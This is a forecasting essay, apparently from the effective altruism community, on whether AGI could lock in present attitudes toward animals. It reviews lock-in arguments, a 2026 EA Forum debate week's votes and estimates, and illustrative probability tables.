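Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is then 50² = 2,500. If events this century moved the odds to 79% and 21%, the variance would fall by about a third, to 0.79 × 0.21 × 100² ≈ 1,660. We would then have a good idea of the outcome, but still a 21% chance of being wrong. The average fall would be the same if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. MacAskill's figure is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in.

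He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as concentrated power and the settlement of space. The figure is his judgment, not a calculation, and he is not confident that the events behind it will happen. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also notes that rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

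Most of his examples concern religion and political power, which rulers usually care about far more than the treatment of animals. The Japanese shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi was an exception. He punished people for hurting dogs and wanted his laws to continue after his death in 1709, but his successor soon repealed most of them. The laws might have lasted if he had had AI systems to enforce them.

### Does lock-in become likelier with time?

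Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* gives no overall probability of lock-in. Its figure of at least 20% concerns only whether stability for trillions of years is possible. But it gives a reason to expect that some features of society will eventually become stable. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, the chance that it will have entered one rises over time. At 0.1% a year, that chance reaches 63% within a thousand years and 99% within five thousand.

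The yearly chance of entering a stable state might fall over time, since people could learn to avoid such states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if stable states ever became permanently unlikely, that would itself be a kind of stability.

This is a good argument that something will be locked in, but it gives little support to the claim that features of the present will be. If lock-in comes three thousand years from now, people will fix whatever attitudes they have then. Present attitudes have a good chance of being locked in only if it happens early. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the main obstacle to early lock-in is getting powerful groups to agree, more than the cost, though AI-enforced treaties might make agreement easier.

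### The debate week vote

Most of the numbers about animals come from a debate that the EA Forum held from 23 to 29 March 2026. Its organiser, Toby Tremlett, first proposed the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", and defined "probably" as 70% in *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026). A reader objected that a sliding scale made no sense with a threshold, because someone who put the chance at 60% should vote no and someone who put it at 80% should vote yes. Tremlett then dropped "probably", although he had written that nobody should agree with a statement that certain.

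Anyone logged in to the EA Forum could vote by placing an icon on a slider between full disagreement and full agreement. For the first few hours, the ends of the slider had no labels. The forum published the final vote as a picture, which Steven Rouk described in the week's discussion thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026). He saw a small majority disagreeing, with one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been.

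These voters were people interested in effective altruism who chose to vote, and several of the most active commenters work on animal welfare. They were not a sample of the public or a panel of forecasters with a record of accuracy. One voter explained his choice with "Vibes, I have no idea", but some put a lot of thought into theirs, and forum users wrote 18 posts for the event, according to *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*.

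The most common reason for disagreeing was that earlier technology had been good for people and terrible for farmed animals. Adam Kruger first voted for slight agreement because he expected AGI to speed up cultivated meat, then moved to slight disagreement when he thought about factory farming. Erich Grunewald accepted the history but expected the trend to reverse, because he thinks meat from animals has little room left to become cheaper or tastier, while the alternatives have a lot. The historical argument also depends heavily on the single case of factory farming, since tractors and cars spared a great many horses and oxen.

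Even a vote at the far end of the scale is hard to interpret. Jim Buhler, who writes about how little anyone can know of long-run effects, voted 0% agree, but he thinks people should hold no opinion on whether AGI will go badly for animals. Tremlett posted a summary by the AI model Claude during the week in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026). It described a cluster of voters at or near zero who thought nobody could answer the question. Their icons appeared beside those of people who were sure the answer was no.

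Jo expected AGI to be good for animals in most futures, but leaned towards disagreeing because of the small chance that AI spreads wildlife to other planets. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still vote differently, if one votes on the most likely outcome and the other on the average outcome.

### What the percentages measure

Eckerström Liedholm gives about a 30% chance that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now, and for animals if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones and the ratio is meaningfully better than today's. He started from 50%, as someone with no information might, and lowered his estimate because he mostly saw reasons for pessimism.

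Under these definitions, a future in which people became immortal and chicken sheds stayed as they are would count as good for humans but not for animals. The remaining 70% therefore covers futures ranging from an unchanged world to a thousand new planets full of starving wildlife, and only some of them involve lock-in.

Tristan Katz, also thinking mainly of wild animals, gave 20% in Tremlett's thread, but his reasoning seems to support a higher figure. He described one kind of future in which AGI helps people make better decisions, which he thought would be great for animals. In another kind, AGI replaces human decision-making, and he thought it would be about equally likely to improve on human values, which would also help animals, or to lock in present ones. If all futures of the first kind and half of the second are good for animals, the chance of a good outcome for them is at least 50%.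 Katz may have had doubts he didn't write down, but the gap shows that an estimate like this may not follow from the argument given for it.

Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, gave 70% in the same thread. He added that this was not high enough to make work on AI's treatment of animals unnecessary. Dickens also reached 70%, and he showed his arithmetic. He gives a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone and a 15% chance that his whole way of thinking about AI is wrong. In another 15% of futures, alignment turns out to be fairly easy and something like today's techniques work. In the remaining 30%, either AI progress is slow or people deliberately stop it, which gives them time to solve alignment properly. He thinks a proper solution has an 80% chance of being good for animals, and today's techniques a 50% chance. The chance that an aligned superintelligence is good for animals is then

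(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.70.

Dickens's estimate is 50% if people don't get more time, because he saw no strong reason to depart from even odds. His overall estimate is higher only because it includes futures in which they get more time.

Lee Wall answered a much narrower question in Tremlett's symposium. Wall thinks there is an over 85% chance that factory farming will not exist a hundred years after AGI arrives, because the best way to make meat, or something better, probably does not involve animals that suffer. This estimate is compatible with Eckerström Liedholm's 30%, since factory farms could close without wild animals faring any better.

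| Estimate | What it is an estimate of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About a third | expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value | MacAskill for Forethought |
| At least 20% | chance that stability for trillions of years is feasible | *AGI and Lock-in* |
| About 30% | chance that AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans | Eckerström Liedholm |
| 20% | the same, with a focus on wild animals | Katz in Tremlett's thread |
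| 70% | the same, for animals generally | Kankyoku in Tremlett's thread |
| 70% | chance that an aligned superintelligence is good for animals | Dickens |
| Over 85% | chance that factory farming is gone a century after AGI | Wall in Tremlett's symposium |

People also disagree about which futures are good for humans. Wall would not say AGI had gone well for humans if it locked in their current values, and Alistair Stewart would probably rule out a world run by a small elite. Such definitions can greatly change someone's estimate of how likely animals are to do well if AGI goes well for humans. For example, two people might both expect 100 equally likely futures in which humans are at least as well off as now. In 40 of them, present values are locked in and animals do badly, and in 35 of the other 60, animals do well. If one person counts all 100 as good for humans and the other excludes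 the 40, their estimates will be 35% and 58%.

### Causes and evidence

Peter Wildeford, another participant in Tremlett's thread, pointed out that people were reading the statement in two ways. On the causal reading, the things that make AGI go well for humans also make it go well for animals. Wildeford was pessimistic about this because he worried that AGI would simply imitate the values of 2025. The fate of animals would then depend on how human morality happened to develop.

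The evidential reading asks what probably happened to animals, given only that AGI went well for humans, by whatever means. Wildeford was more hopeful on this reading, because such a world has probably become very rich and technologically advanced, and factory farming may not suit a society that is mostly digital or lives in space. He hedged between the two readings and voted near the middle.

The two answers can support opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factory farms close in 70 of every 100 futures in which AGI goes well for humans, and in every future in which it goes badly, because a rogue AI has killed the people who ate the meat. Someone who reads the statement as a question about evidence will answer 70%. Someone who asks what good alignment does for farmed animals will answer that it raises the chance that factory farms continue from zero to 30%.

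Buhler argued similarly in the thread that AI safety work cannot be credited with ending animal farming if it also preserves the humans who farm. This probably explains some of the gap between optimists and pessimists, but not all of it, because Eckerström Liedholm and Kankyoku both answered the evidential question and their answers still differed by 40 percentage points.

### Discounting what nobody can foresee

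Vaintrob and West expect little about the world to be the same in 2035. They advise ignoring what a pledge about hens might achieve after the transition unless there is a specific reason to expect it to last, and this advice applies to campaigns of every kind. Their reason is that an effect nobody can trace is about as likely to be harmful as helpful, not that nothing will last.

They think that before the transition, even a simple discount of 10% a year would be better than none. A pledge would then have a 35% chance of still mattering after ten years and a 0.5% chance after fifty. But a constant discount does not account for lock-in. If the ten dangerous years ended with AI systems enforcing whatever rules were left, the chance would stay near 35% from then on.

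Vaintrob and West allow for this by making an exception for moments of lock-in, so their advice is most useful as a requirement to name the mechanism that would cause lock-in. A treaty enforced by AI patrols would meet that requirement, but an opinion poll showing sympathy for pigs would not. Their advice also concerns what people can achieve by acting now, which is different from what will last. People might go on giving priority to humans for a million years even if no campaign today could predictably strengthen or weaken that priority.

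Dickens draws a firmer conclusion in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026). He thinks the only plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that superintelligence makes the world radically strange. He rejects a future in which AI transforms everything else but factory farms continue. That seems right about farms as they now exist, and it counts against any estimate that gives a state's food law a good chance of surviving. It is a weaker argument against the survival of moral attitudes, because people able to build machines around the sun could still think that a human matters more than a pig.

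At Tremlett's symposium, Jo said there was no track record for judging what would carry over into a world with AGI. Jo suggested that different groups might make different bets, with some fighting bans on cultivated meat and others planning for a world in which the bans no longer matter.

### No better than chance?

Buhler is more doubtful. In Tremlett's thread, he argued that many considerations could each reverse the answer to whether AGI will be good for animals, and that everyone is certainly missing some of them. Even someone who knew them all, he argued, would have to weigh theory against evidence by a judgment that nobody could inspect. He sees little reason to think such judgments do better than chance.

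Judgments about whether cultivated meat is good for animals can easily reverse as more of its effects are considered. If it closes cattle ranches, cattle benefit. Some of the pasture then becomes forest, where more insects and small birds live and die, which is bad if most wild animals have bad lives. But people who no longer eat animals may become more willing to help wild ones, which would be good. Nobody knows how many more effects there are, or whether cultivated meat would seem good or bad after counting them all.

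Declining to judge is different from saying 50%, because someone who thought the chance was 50% would accept a bet at slightly better than even odds. Buhler thinks nobody should base their priorities on any assumption about the answer. Eckerström Liedholm treats ignorance as a reason to start at 50% and then adjusts for what he knows. Buhler argues that this adjustment may be worthless.

MacAskill replies that people who are this sceptical about everything except extinction often also want to prevent an AI takeover. A takeover would probably leave behind a growing civilisation of AI systems, so to think it bad in the long run, they must judge that this civilisation would be worse than ours. If they can make that judgment, they have no obvious reason to refuse to compare two human futures.

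Extinction is not a clear exception either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space at about 50%. If the two are independent, the chance that this region stays empty is at most about a quarter. Saving humanity would therefore mostly change who lives here, and its value depends on how good the different civilisations would be. This is a strong reply to people who doubt other long-run effects but not those of extinction, though it doesn't answer someone who is equally doubtful about all of them.

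A better answer to Buhler is to ask narrower questions. Whether AGI will be good for animals overall depends on which animals can feel, whether wild animals' lives are worth living and how many planets people will settle. Forecasters can estimate whether cultivated meat will be legal in Florida in 2100 without knowing any of this. They could still be badly wrong, and on the longest timescales no one will be around to correct them, but they can learn from how long past laws have lasted, as Freitas-Groff did. Whether a feature will be locked in is a similarly narrow question, and it is much harder to say whether locking it in would be good.

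### An illustration with invented numbers

A feature of the present will be locked in only if it survives the transition, becomes permanent, and withstands later reflection and falling costs. The figures below are invented to show how these three tests combine. Each figure is the chance that a feature passes that test, given that it has passed the tests to the left.

| Feature | Survives the transition | Becomes permanent | Withstands reflection and falling costs | Locked in |
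|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on cultivated meat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Conservationism | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Human priority | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |

The chance of becoming permanent has the largest influence on all three results. If permanence were certain, they would rise to 20%, 35% and 40%, whereas if survival were certain instead, they would rise only to 5%, 10% and 15%. Human priority comes out six times as likely to be locked in as the ban because it is twice as likely to survive and three times as likely to become permanent. Permanence is also the hardest of the three to estimate, since it may depend on what a few people want in a situation nobody has been in.

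Giving every feature the same 0.5 chance of withstanding reflection is generous to the ban, because few people would defend it once there were no ranchers to protect. At 0.1, the ban's total would fall to 0.4%. If conservationism's figure were 0.8, because people like Soulé would still value natural processes after any amount of thought, its total would rise to about 11%, almost level with human priority. Human priority could therefore stay ahead of the ban despite quite large mistakes in the numbers, but it would not keep its lead over conservationism.

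The tests also affect each other. People who made a feature permanent might forbid anyone to reconsider it. If such bans raised the last figure to 0.9 in every row, the totals would be 3.6%, 12.6% and 21.6%. People who insisted on centuries of reflection before making anything permanent would fix fewer features in place, but nearly all of those would last.

If a forecaster estimated each figure without considering these links between the tests, multiplying the figures would be unreliable, for the same reason that McKay's 11% for cultivated meat is uncertain. The true totals could then be as high as 10% for the ban, 20% for conservationism and 30% for human priority.

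The features are also linked to one another. One event, such as a handover of government to AI systems told to keep everything as it was, could lock in all three at once. The chance that at least one of the three is locked in would be about 20% if they were independent, but 12% if the two less likely features became permanent only in futures where human priority did too.

The other 88% for human priority would include some futures with a different attitude locked in. For example, society might have permanently adopted the opposite view and given a pig's pain the same weight as a person's. The chance that some attitude to animals gets locked in is therefore higher than the chance that today's does.

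### How much time is left to change things

Eckerström Liedholm guesses that the sooner AGI arrives, the worse it will be for animals. If it comes within about five years and goes well for humans, he expects it to go only marginally well for them. There would be little time to work out how to make AGI go well for animals, or for people to start caring more about wild animals.

If the transition to transformative AI starts late, attitudes have time to change before anyone can lock them in. A slow transition also lets legislators see what AI can do and write laws about it while they still hold power.

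A short transition should therefore help attitudes survive, because nearly everyone who holds them will still be alive and in charge. Suppose it raised human priority's chance of surviving from 0.8 to 0.9. The total would rise from 12% to 13.5%. Conservationism would also be more likely to survive, say 0.8 instead of 0.7. But the most obvious way to make it permanent is a treaty, and governments took nearly two decades to agree on the one for the high seas. If having less time cut the chance of permanence from 0.2 to 0.1, the total for conservationism would fall from 7% to 4%.

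A slower transition would not necessarily favour animals, because more American states could ban cultivated meat in the meantime. Eight did so in less than two years. Some existing bans could also expire before the transition ends. If it ended in 2028, the bans in Indiana and Texas could have lapsed while South Dakota's remained in force. If it ended in 2032, all three could have lapsed. Florida's ban has no end date, so AI inspectors could end up enforcing it in either case.
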